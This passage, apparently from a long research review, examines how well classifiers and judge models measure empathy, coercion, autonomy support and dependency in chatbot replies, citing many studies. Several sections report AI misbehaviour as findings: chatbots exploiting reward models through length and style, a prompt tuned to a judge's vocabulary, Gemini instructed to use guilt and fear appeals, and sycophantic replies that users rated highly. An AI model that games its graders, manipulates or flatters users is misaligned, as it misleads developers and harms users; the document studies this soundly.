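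The grader relies on phrases such as "you know best", so the flat result could hide a real change. The average could also stay flat if scores rose on some prompts and fell on others. The team chose the prompts to provoke disempowering replies, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

### Training a chatbot on an empathy score

Training a chatbot against a score can affect its replies more than using the score to select among candidates, because training changes which candidates the chatbot generates. A phrase that starts out in 5% of candidates can end up in nearly all of them.

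In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to score well with two judge models, one for empathy and one for sounding human. The empathy judge compared each reply with a reference answer, and the chatbot was rewarded for doing better. On test items from the annotators who had supplied its training data, the judge picked the more empathic reply 93.30% of the time. When a different chatbot, Kimi-K2, had written the replies, the figure fell to 69.00%. A choice counted as correct only if the judge made it with the replies in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower figure matters more because training produces replies increasingly unlike those the judge learned from.

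WorldPM, a larger reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same preferences, scored higher on both tests, at 98.00% and 78.29%. It gives each reply its own score, so the test of order didn't apply. But when they used WorldPM to train the chatbot, the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data were typically longer, and it had learned to favour length regardless of content.

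Of the two judges of human-sounding language, the one with the better test results was again easier to exploit. One judge read only the reply, while the other also read the conversation. The reply-only judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary test items (90.83% against 89.45%) and far better on items chosen to fool judges (90.6% against 31.3%). But training with it led the chatbot to produce natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in context, so the team used the other judge.

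The team also trained the empathy judge by rewarding it for reaching the right verdict through sound reasoning. When they rewarded only the verdict, its reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out items fell. They found that it had begun to exploit stylistic features.

The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated emotional conversations, while the model it was built from succeeded in none. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the reference answers used in training and judged the conversations, so some of this large improvement may come from the chatbot learning to produce responses that Gemini rates highly.

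### Counsellors that push less

An accurate score can also leave out something that matters. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps a client work through mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. When the client argues against changing, the counsellor should neither argue back nor drop the subject.

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, rated replies to such clients on two scales from 0 to 3. They rated "goal persistence" by whether the reply keeps the conversation on the change, and "relational attunement" by whether it reflects the client's position and respects their autonomy. The second scale is therefore close to autonomy support. They then used DPO to train three open models of seven to eight billion parameters to avoid confrontational replies. The preferred replies in the training data scored well on both scales.

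A judge model compared the trained and untrained models' replies to 142 held-out moments of resistance. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's reply, averaged over three training runs, with ties counted as half.

| Model | Preferred on goal persistence | Preferred on attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

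All three models became less persistent, but only Qwen3 and Llama became clearly more attuned. When one client said he drank five or six beers over an evening, the untrained Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained version agreed with him that the total mattered less than how he drank. A developer who scored only attunement would either miss changes like this or count them as progress.

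Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to training against confrontation. As evidence, they report that adding one sentence of instructions to Qwen3's prompt raised its attunement figure to 81%, while persistence fell only to 45%, a drop that could be due to chance. But fine-tuning Qwen3 on the good replies alone lowered persistence to 35%, so training against confrontation may not be the only cause.

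These results depend on the judge, which the team validated more thoroughly than most. The team used different model families to write the replies, label the training data and judge the results. Two judges from different families often disagreed about whether a reply was persistent, with a kappa of 0.33. After the team required a judge to quote the words that kept the goal alive, kappa rose to 0.60, though on a different set of replies.

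They also compared the scores with expert labels of real counselling sessions. Counsellors' replies averaged 1.56 for attunement in sessions labelled good and 0.49 in those labelled poor. Persistence was slightly higher in the poor sessions (1.95 against 1.66), and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence that the attunement score tracks something experts value and that the scales measure different things.

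The evidence for the persistence score is weaker. Three people with counselling training rated 96 replies, and their average agreement on persistence was 0.13 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.42 on attunement. One rater counted pushy replies as persistent. If the judge did the same, training a model to be less pushy would lower its persistence score even if it kept to the goal just as well.

The comparisons in the table also did not require quotes. The judge was asked only which reply better kept the session's goal alive. On the full persistence scale, Qwen3 averaged 2.92 both before and after training. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to scores already being near the maximum. People also judged 50 of the comparisons, which provides the most direct check on them. When the judge and the human majority both had a preference, they agreed 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on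 attunement.

### How well the remedies work

If a second model evaluates the selected replies, they aren't graded by the same score that chose them. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and evaluated it with three other judges. The table compares the chatbot's results with those of the best earlier method on EMPA, a benchmark of empathy tailored to each user.

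| Judge | Best earlier method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.10 | 95.77 | 43.67 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.11 | 83.54 | 55.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.42 | 38.44 | 13.02 |

All three judges found an improvement, which makes it less likely that the chatbot merely exploited one model's quirks. But the size of the gain varied fourfold between judges, so no single judge's figure is reliable.

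A separate judge can also share the classifier's errors, which inflates the estimated gain. Suppose the classifier and the judge each correlate at 0.5 with the construct. If their errors are unrelated, their scores correlate at 0.25, and choosing the response the classifier scores highest out of five raises the judge's score by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.5, the judge's correlation with the construct, gives the true gain of 0.58. If shared errors raise the correlation between the two scores to 0.6, the same calculation gives 1.40, although the true gain is still 0.58.

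**Ensembles.** Averaging the scores of several classifiers works well when they make different mistakes. If three classifiers each correlate at 0.5 with the construct and their errors are independent, their average correlates with it at 0.71. If shared errors make the classifiers correlate with each other at 0.7, the average correlates with the construct at only 0.56. Classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to share errors. Aouad and colleagues cite research that found ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

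Choosing from fewer candidates limits the damage from rare cues, as the phrase example shows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of candidates at random, and HedgeTune, which searches for the best strength of selection. In training, a developer can penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early, and didn't give better replies for the same amount of change from the original behaviour.

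Milder training also reduces the benefit. When Chen and colleagues loosened this constraint on Qwen3, attunement rose from 61% to 73%, but persistence fell from 40% to 26%. The score used for selection keeps rising past the best training strength, so a developer can find that strength only by measuring the qualities that matter.

**Length penalties.** Penalising long replies would have helped against WorldPM's preference for length, although Zhang and colleagues found on inspection that longer replies were often better. A length penalty does nothing about other cues. Chen and colleagues' Qwen3 wrote replies about as long after training as before (49 words against 51). Wahi describes a system whose prompt was revised to imitate a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed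 the same.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to how WorldPM rewarded the chatbot, and both delayed the exploitation without preventing it. One compared each reply with a reference answer, which delayed the exploitation from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The other gave an all-or-nothing reward instead of a continuous one.

**Fresh human ratings.** The most direct check is to have people compare the selected reply with a random candidate for the same message, without knowing which is which. They need to rate selected replies because selection favors replies that the classifier overrates. In the phrase example, about five of 100 random candidates contain the phrase, compared with 81 of 100 top-scoring replies from sets of 32. Raters would soon notice the pattern in the selected replies and could easily miss it in the random ones.

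Smaller gains take more ratings to detect. If half of the variation in ratings is noise, about 90 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.58 standard deviations. Detecting the gain of 0.12 from the pooled example would take nearly 1,500 pairs. A developer should also repeat the ratings after changing the chatbot or the classifier, because either change can affect which kind of reply scores highest.

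## Comparison with expert judgments

Expert ratings are a better criterion for the pressure a reply applies than for whether the user felt less free. A psychiatrist who reads "I'd be lonely if you went" can establish that it meets a definition learned in training, such as that of a guilt appeal, but can't tell from the text whether the user who received it felt pressured, amused or touched.

### Experts, models and crowdworkers on empathy

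In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, language models and crowdworkers rate the same 200 text conversations, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. Fifty conversations came from each of four collections, and each collection has its own framework, or set of rating questions. The four frameworks have 21 questions in total.

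| Framework | Scale | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1 to 5 | Empathy, relevance, fluency |
| EPITOME | 0 to 2 | Emotional reactions, explorations (asking about the person's experience), interpretations |
| Perceived Empathy | 1 to 7 | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical advice; effort |
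| Lend an Ear | 1 to 5 | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding, unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions |

The three experts were among the paper's authors. Two are senior professors of communication. One has led hundreds of workshops on empathic communication, and the other has published many papers on social support and advice. The third is a junior scholar who trained with the workshop leader. They had only a brief overview of the frameworks, so Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what experts could reach with practice rounds and a detailed codebook.

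The table shows agreement on some of the questions, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The first column gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare the median expert rating with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating and with the crowd's average rating.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
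|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply conveyed understanding, which may help explain why Jisun had so much trouble with the "interpretations" scale. The model tended to do well on the same questions as the experts (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions), while the crowd's results correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.17).

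Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Part of the difference may be because up to 11 crowdworkers rated each of these conversations, and one misreading was enough for a conversation to count towards the 48%.

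The model had an advantage over the crowd because its prompt included instruction in these experts' standards, and most crowdworkers had no such instruction. The prompt contained three examples from each collection with the experts' scores, along with an account of empathic communication based on the researchers' reading of the literature.

The result for "dismissing emotions" matters most for coercion and dependency, because it's one of the few questions about a supporter treating someone badly. The model also fell furthest short of the experts on this question. A developer who finds that a judge model's ratings match those of experts on warmth shouldn't assume that they also match on mistreatment.

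Experts' ratings of different qualities also overlapped heavily. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. Nearly all the questions may measure the same thing, or the experts may have shown a halo effect too, with their overall impression influencing each answer. Either way, expert ratings may be a poor benchmark for how strongly a classifier's scores for different qualities should correlate.

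### Why expert agreement sets the level

If experts disagree about a reply, no model can match all of them. A kappa of 0.5 between a model and an expert would be poor for practical advice, where experts agree with each other at 0.77, but surprisingly good for interpretations, where they agree at 0.29. Comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other also helps show whether the problem is the model or the rubric. Pita cites a study of "authority", the moral construct in his own experiment, in which the best human annotator reached an F1 of 0.67 against the other coders and the best language model reached only 0.25. People could apply that definition, so the problem was the model. When experts agree poorly, the developer should check the rubric first.

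Kumar and colleagues argue that agreement between experts is a better benchmark than a classifier's F1 against a single "true" label, partly because F1 depends heavily on the scale. When they compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16% on the full seven-point scale. When they split the scale in two, F1 ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the cutoff.

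However, expert agreement isn't a strict ceiling, and the medians of 0.58 and 0.60 aren't quite comparable. The first compares two individual experts, while the second compares the model with the median of three, which contains less random error. Treating 0.58 as the reliability of one expert's ratings, the reliability of three combined is:

(3 × 0.58) / (1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.81

By Spearman's formula, a fourth expert as good as the others would correlate with the combined rating at about √(0.58 × 0.81), or 0.68. A model that measured exactly what the experts measure, with no random error, would reach √0.81, or 0.90. Gemini's 0.60 is therefore probably a little lower than another expert would score, although it is slightly higher than the 0.58 correlation between individual experts.

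The same reasoning helps explain the surprising result for interpretations, where the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. Two experts agreed at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median rating mostly follows the two who agree, so a model whose ratings are close to theirs can match the median well.

### Students in place of clinicians

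*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *Rolling With Resistance*) comes closer to measuring relational qualities, because it covers rapport between therapist and client as well as single turns. The researchers wrote a prompt for each quality and checked the model's ratings against those of 27 university students who had taken psychology courses and attended a training workshop.

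The table gives the main results. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, produced all the model ratings in it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than between raters.

| Quality | Items | Students per item | ICC between students | ICC, model and students | Plain correlation, model and students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
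| Emotional reactions | 50 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | 50 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Explorations | 50 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Client's self-disclosure | 150 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Rapport | 200 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

These ICCs describe averaged ratings. For rapport, an ICC of 0.72 for the average of six students implies an ICC of only about 0.30 for a single student. The averages are still a reasonable criterion, but a developer who used one student per conversation would get much noisier labels. Chen and colleagues also refined their prompts by testing them on annotated data, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

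A classifier that agrees with student raters may not agree with clinicians. This may hardly matter for explorations, since most people can recognise a question about someone's feelings. It matters more when lay readers tend to make the same mistake, as many of Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers did with dismissive replies. Training may prevent such mistakes, but the workers who rated the EPITOME conversations had up to an hour of training and still agreed with experts on explorations less than experts agreed with each other. A developer with a limited budget could have students rate everything and clinicians rate a random hundred of the same items, then check whether the two groups differ in a consistent direction.

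Chen and colleagues then applied the scores to 1,573 therapy sessions with 37 clients. As they had predicted, clients disclosed slightly more after a turn in which the therapist showed empathy (a standardised coefficient of 0.086). They had also expected rapport in the previous session to increase disclosure, but it made no difference (−0.003). In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, one prediction of the network failed, which may mean that the theory is wrong or that one session is too short a period. Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that their prompt produces ratings of rapport from an observer's point of view. Earlier research found that observers' and clients' views of the relationship are only weakly related, so better agreement with observers wouldn't make the scores reflect the client's view.

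### Counting confrontation in counselling sessions

Researchers have spent more than a decade automating the coding of motivational interviewing, which has codes for confrontation and for emphasising the client's autonomy, among others. *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) used transcripts of 148 sessions about alcohol or drugs. Three part-time coders had trained for three months and then taken about nine months to code the sessions. The model learned which words and short phrases went with each code, such as "sounds like" with reflections.

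Given a random pair of turns, one with a code and one without, the model ranked the turn with the code higher 72% of the time on average, and between 62% and 81% of the time for individual codes. It did better on session totals than on single turns, probably because some errors cancelled out. For the ratio of reflections to questions, the coders' ICC was 0.83 and the model's was 0.66. For the share of reflections that were complex, meaning they add something the client only implied, the ICC was 0.52 for the coders and 0.10 for the model. Atkins's *Automated reporting on therapist's fidelity to motivational interviewing* describes a later system that was trained on 356 coded sessions and gave therapists automatic feedback.

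However, the 2014 model covered only the 12 codes that appeared in at least 2% of turns. Confrontation and any separate code for emphasising autonomy were too rare to be included. For autonomy, the closest code was "MI spirit", a broad code for the method's overall manner. This code was difficult for both the coders and the model.

The same problem appears with a newer model. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two certified practitioners on 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions, in which a chatbot played the adolescent. Without special training, GPT-4.1 matched the practitioners well on giving information (kappa of 0.91) and open questions (0.66 and 0.69). It found no complex reflections, while one practitioner found four and the other three. One practitioner coded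 confrontation once, and neither the other practitioner nor GPT-4.1 agreed. Agreement on confrontation was therefore at least 98.6%, but the study contains almost no evidence about whether the practitioners or GPT-4.1 can detect it.

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of examples by having Gemini 2.5 Pro play a directive therapist in 15 transcripts. They mixed these with 85 ordinary ones, and a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist coded all 100 without being told who or what had written the therapist's lines. Their ICC was 0.99 for confrontation, based on 329 instances, and 0.83 for emphasising autonomy, based on only eight.

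The 0.99 is much higher than the 0.36 that Tabassum's coders reached on a scale combining choice and safety, and the design probably explains much of the difference. If all 329 confrontations were in the 15 directive transcripts, each would contain about 22. The ICC would then be about 0.98 even if each coder's counts for those transcripts were typically off by three, because the counts for the two kinds of transcript would differ so much. Clinicians can evidently recognise blatant confrontation, but these transcripts don't test whether they agree about guilt in a friendly message, which a coercion classifier also has to handle.

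Jha and colleagues' main experiment shows that expert coding leaves out how patients would respond. Three language models wrote a new version of each therapist turn in 34 real sessions, while the patient's words stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist who had conducted them in seven. Among the reflections, 96% of the models' were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models did better by the coding manual, but no patient ever received their replies. The psychiatrist's turns had a median of seven words and the models' between 27 and 46, and a patient might well have talked less to a therapist who talked that much.

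These coding schemes cover what a counsellor does within a session and do not include dependency. A clinician who wanted to rate dependency would need a different instrument.

### What social scientists usually check

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined how researchers validate such measurements. They screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and 2025 and found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks.

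In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one, they asked the model whether a post was offensive but didn't explain what counted as offensive. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues argue that without a definition, the concept's meaning depends on the model's interpretation, and that nobody can trace where that interpretation came from.

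Researchers reported no validation for eight of the tasks. For most of the other 42, they compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, usually human labels. Desai and colleagues count this as convergent validity, and it was by far the most common check. For 28 of the 42 tasks, the researchers used only one kind of evidence.

The human labels were often hard to assess. Annotators ranged from domain experts to students and crowdworkers, and many papers didn't specify which. Five papers gave no figure for agreement between annotators. In others, the researchers compared the model with an existing computational tool, such as a word-counting program, usually without checking whether that tool worked on their material. Desai and colleagues warn that relying on earlier measurements alone risks "laundering past poor conceptualizations" into new systems. A small coercion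 classifier trained on a judge model's labels carries the same risk.

Two coders each took about half of the survey's papers, and the lead coder reviewed the other's work, so there is no measure of independent agreement between coders for these counts. The 27 papers also cover social science in general, not relational qualities. Still, they appeared in journals with demanding reviewers, and developers of commercial chatbots seem unlikely to routinely do more checks than these papers report.

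### When experts belong to the same school

Experts may agree because they learned the same assumptions. For example, Lend an Ear, which draws on motivational interviewing, treats unsolicited advice as something to avoid, while Perceived Empathy counts practical advice as a form of support. The experts agreed well on both questions, at 0.69 and 0.77. This shows that they can recognise advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice helps. If a rubric treats all directive advice as a failure to support autonomy, experts trained in the same approach may confirm a low score for "Call an ambulance now".

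Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that experts and recipients see replies differently. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On the six questions with such ratings, crowdworkers agreed with recipients at a median kappa of 0.33 and experts at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously out of politeness. This could raise kappa even if the two groups preferred different replies, because kappa depends on the level of the ratings as well as their order. Correlations would show whether crowdworkers are better than experts at judging which replies recipients value.

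One answer to the objection is that non-experts share the experts' standards. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) reports that participants reliably recognised that replies following these norms expressed more empathy. People can apparently recognise this quality even when their own replies lack it. But this finding supports the norms only as a description of empathy. A reply can express a lot of empathy without giving someone what they needed, such as a firm warning not to confront a stalker.

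If training together had produced the experts' agreement, the workshop leader and the junior scholar should have agreed much more than the other pairs. The median kappas for the three pairs were 0.55, 0.60 and 0.54, so that relationship can't have made much difference. But all three experts study communication, and this comparison can't reveal assumptions common to the whole field.

A stronger test would use experts whose training conflicts. A developer could ask for ratings of the same replies from motivational interviewing counsellors, who are taught to avoid being directive, and crisis workers, who sometimes have to give instructions. If both groups call a reply coercive, their ratings are unlikely to reflect just one school's dislike of directness. If they disagree, the score depends on the raters' views about advice, and the developer can report it under a narrower name, such as "unsolicited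 advice".

Client outcomes can also be used to defend expert criteria, since a school's assumptions deserve more trust if clients do better when therapists follow them, but the evidence is mixed. Atkins and colleagues cite promising findings that link motivational interviewing skills to better outcomes. They also cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies, covering other therapies too, in which the correlation between therapists' rated adherence or competence and patients' outcomes was close to zero on average. Correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.73 across the studies, which had only about 40 patients each, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

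## Comparison with users' own judgments and later outcomes

The woman who received "I'd be lonely if you went" knows whether the message made her feel guilty and whether she felt able to ignore it. To the extent that coercion means feeling less free, and autonomy support means feeling that one's own choices count, her report is the most direct evidence of either.

Suppose a user decides to stay at home one evening after reading a message. An observer has little ground for contradicting her about whether she felt pressured. But people often can't tell what influenced a decision, so she may not know whether the message changed hers, and she can't yet know whether she will regret staying at home. Someone who grew up with guilt appeals may not notice one.

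Users may also not keep track of how their conversations usually go. *RealCompanion* (2026) analyses the message logs of ten people who used a companion chatbot. The chatbot opened the exchange on 217 of 430 participant-days, and the paper lists this among facts a survey would be unlikely to reveal.

Dependency is harder still to check, because the same person can give conflicting answers about it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots and also gave them existing measures of AI dependence. Their answers did not match their scores well. Participants' descriptions suggested that frequency of use may be a better sign of dependence than session length.

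### Text scores beside users' ratings

The largest comparison comes from customer support and concerns satisfaction rather than coercion. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label each customer's tone and, with a separate prompt, estimate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 in 70,450 conversations between a fundraising platform and its customers. Customers had rated 3,911 of these conversations on the same scale.

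Only 355 of those ratings were low (3 or less). The satisfaction estimate flagged about 216 conversations as low-rated. About 110 of those flags were correct, so it missed about 245 of the low ratings. It matched customers' ratings 91% of the time on whether the conversation had gone well, but labeling every conversation a success would have matched them just as often.

Many of the customers the model missed were polite. One wrote that the platform had taken a donation twice and not refunded it, and called the experience "a definite run around". The model estimated a 4, but the customer gave a 1. A coercion classifier that relied on signs of discomfort in users' replies would likewise miss people who answer manipulative farewells politely, as many did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

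*Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) comes closer to relational qualities. It uses 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese between professional or trainee counsellors and people playing clients, who afterwards scored the counsellor on 20 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the counsellors' 306,495 utterances into 11 strategies and rated the clients' distress throughout each session.

Affirmation, meaning praise for the client's strengths or efforts, made up 9.9% of utterances in the best-rated third of sessions and 6.5% in the worst-rated third. Distress also fell more in sessions with more affirmation. Reflection, the most valued skill in motivational interviewing, had almost no correlation with the change in distress (0.02). Suggestions were associated with falling distress, although unsolicited advice counts against a supporter in some expert frameworks.

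| Text-based score | What it was compared with | Size of correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated satisfaction (Potteiger) | Customer's rating | 0.47 | 22% |
| Tone (Potteiger) | Customer's rating | 0.36 | 13% |
| Share of affirmations (Inaba) | Fall in distress, as rated by Gemini | 0.20 | 4% |
| Quality predicted from strategies (Inaba) | Fall in distress reported by help-seekers in ESConv | 0.07 | 0.5% |

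The last column is the square of the rank correlation, so it describes variation in rank order. Model error doesn't account for all of the unexplained variation, because noise in the customers' ratings also lowers the correlations. Customers may also have been rating the refund policy, while the model rated the conversation.

The counselling figures have different weaknesses. Gemini produced both the strategy labels and the distress ratings from the same transcripts, so any tendency to rate warm exchanges as calm would create an association between the two. The people playing clients had no real distress to relieve. Counsellors may also find more to praise as a client recovers. The association held when Inaba checked for timing and differences between counsellors, but it remains a correlation. In the bottom row, where people reported their own feelings, the text explained almost none of the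 variation in the outcome.

*Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) measured support for autonomy both in the text and in the participants' experience. A chatbot led 36 couples through personal questions, and one version also prompted partners to support each other's autonomy, competence and sense of connection. Two coders rated how far each partner did so, with high agreement (kappa of at least 0.8).

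The prompts changed the chatbot's text as intended. Coded support for autonomy was much higher in the phases where the prompts called for it than in the question phases, with an effect size of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. But changes in participants' satisfaction of the same three needs did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot (p = 0.41).

Participants had started at 5.76 out of 7 on need satisfaction, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect any but large effects. The null result may therefore be due more to the questionnaire than to the coding. Partners may also have discounted support they had just watched a chatbot request. "I trust you to decide" looks the same in a log whether someone volunteered it or followed a prompt. A more direct test would correlate the coded support each person received with the change in how supported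 that person felt.

### Classifier signals and self-reported dependence

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closest to testing dependency classifiers against users' own reports. On the live platform, they could match survey answers to classifier results for about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for loneliness, dependence and similar themes more often. This is useful convergent evidence, but a user can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it.

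*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants completed a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and the researchers ran the classifiers on the conversations.

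| Comparison | Classifier signals | Self-reported dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier against lighter users | More frequent | Higher |
| Text against voice | More frequent overall | Higher, at equal daily use |
| Personal against open-ended conversations | More frequent | Lower, at equal daily use |

Time spent using the chatbot could produce the apparent agreement in the top row without any link between the two measures. The classifiers mark a whole conversation if any message in it triggers them. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, they would wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 45% of sixty-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in an appendix. A stricter test would compare people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time.

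In the bottom row, the two measures move in opposite directions. Participants in the personal condition wrote emotionally because the researchers gave them prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". The classifiers detected the emotional language, but these participants reported slightly less dependence than those who chose their own topics.

Phang and colleagues also compared the classifier results with participants' scores near the start of the trial. Lonelier participants showed more emotional cues in their conversations. The classifier results showed no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, which a developer would most want such classifiers to detect. Participants may have had too little emotional dependence for a pattern to appear, because their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

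Another set of classifiers in the trial was designed to detect poor treatment of the user. They marked 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of text messages. Yet at equal daily use, people with the engaging voice reported less dependence than people with text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice mode may have cut users off mid-thought, in which case the classifier was partly measuring interruptions.

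On the platform, voice conversations triggered most classifiers more often than text conversations did. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to voice or text, voice conversations triggered them less often. Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional contact choose voice. If so, a developer who compared the two products by their platform scores would have mistaken a difference between users for an effect of voice.

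### Guilt appeals and what people then do

For coercion, the best comparison so far uses people's behaviour instead of their reports. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question, and participants then had chances to act on their view, for example by signing a petition. For the experiments on public policy, a judge model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear.

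When the researchers told the model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted. Across conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning other people was associated with more.

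The negative correlation may mean that guilt appeals backfire. But a model probably uses them when someone is already resisting, and then the correlation would be negative even if the appeals worked. Researchers would have to insert guilt appeals at random points to tell these explanations apart. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

Despite this result, the judge may have been right about which replies contained guilt appeals. Threats can fail, and a person who refuses may still have felt pressured. Compliance alone is therefore a poor criterion for a coercion score.

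### When users approve of what the classifier flags

Users' ratings and observers' judgments sometimes conflict. In the Claude.ai data from Sharma and colleagues, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received an above-average share of thumbs up. This held for all three kinds of potential and across subject areas.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs up was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or made value judgments that weren't theirs. It was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

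The low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they seem. The judge model identified these actions largely from remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so it selected users partly because they had said they were unhappy. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to rate the chatbot poorly for confirming it.

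In experiments on flattery, users' ratings similarly conflict with its effects on them. In one part of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict live with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the sycophantic version rated its responses 0.38 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 1.06 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points. A developer who used users' ratings as the criterion would conclude that a classifier penalising such replies was giving low scores to good responses.

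There are three ways to read a conflict like this, and they predict different things.

| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong | Users still approve weeks later, do no worse than similar users, and can explain why deferring suited them |
| Users misjudge their interests | Approval falls once they learn how things turned out, or they do worse by standards they hold themselves |
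| The two measure different things | Users rate the reply as helpful or comforting, but agree with the classifier when asked about pressure or whose decision it was |

A thumbs up fits the last reading particularly well because it covers a whole conversation and doesn't reveal what the user liked. Someone who asked for a breakup message may give a thumbs up because it was well written. Sharma and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. It would take a developer very little effort to ask two questions, one about helpfulness and one about pressure.

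### Asking again later

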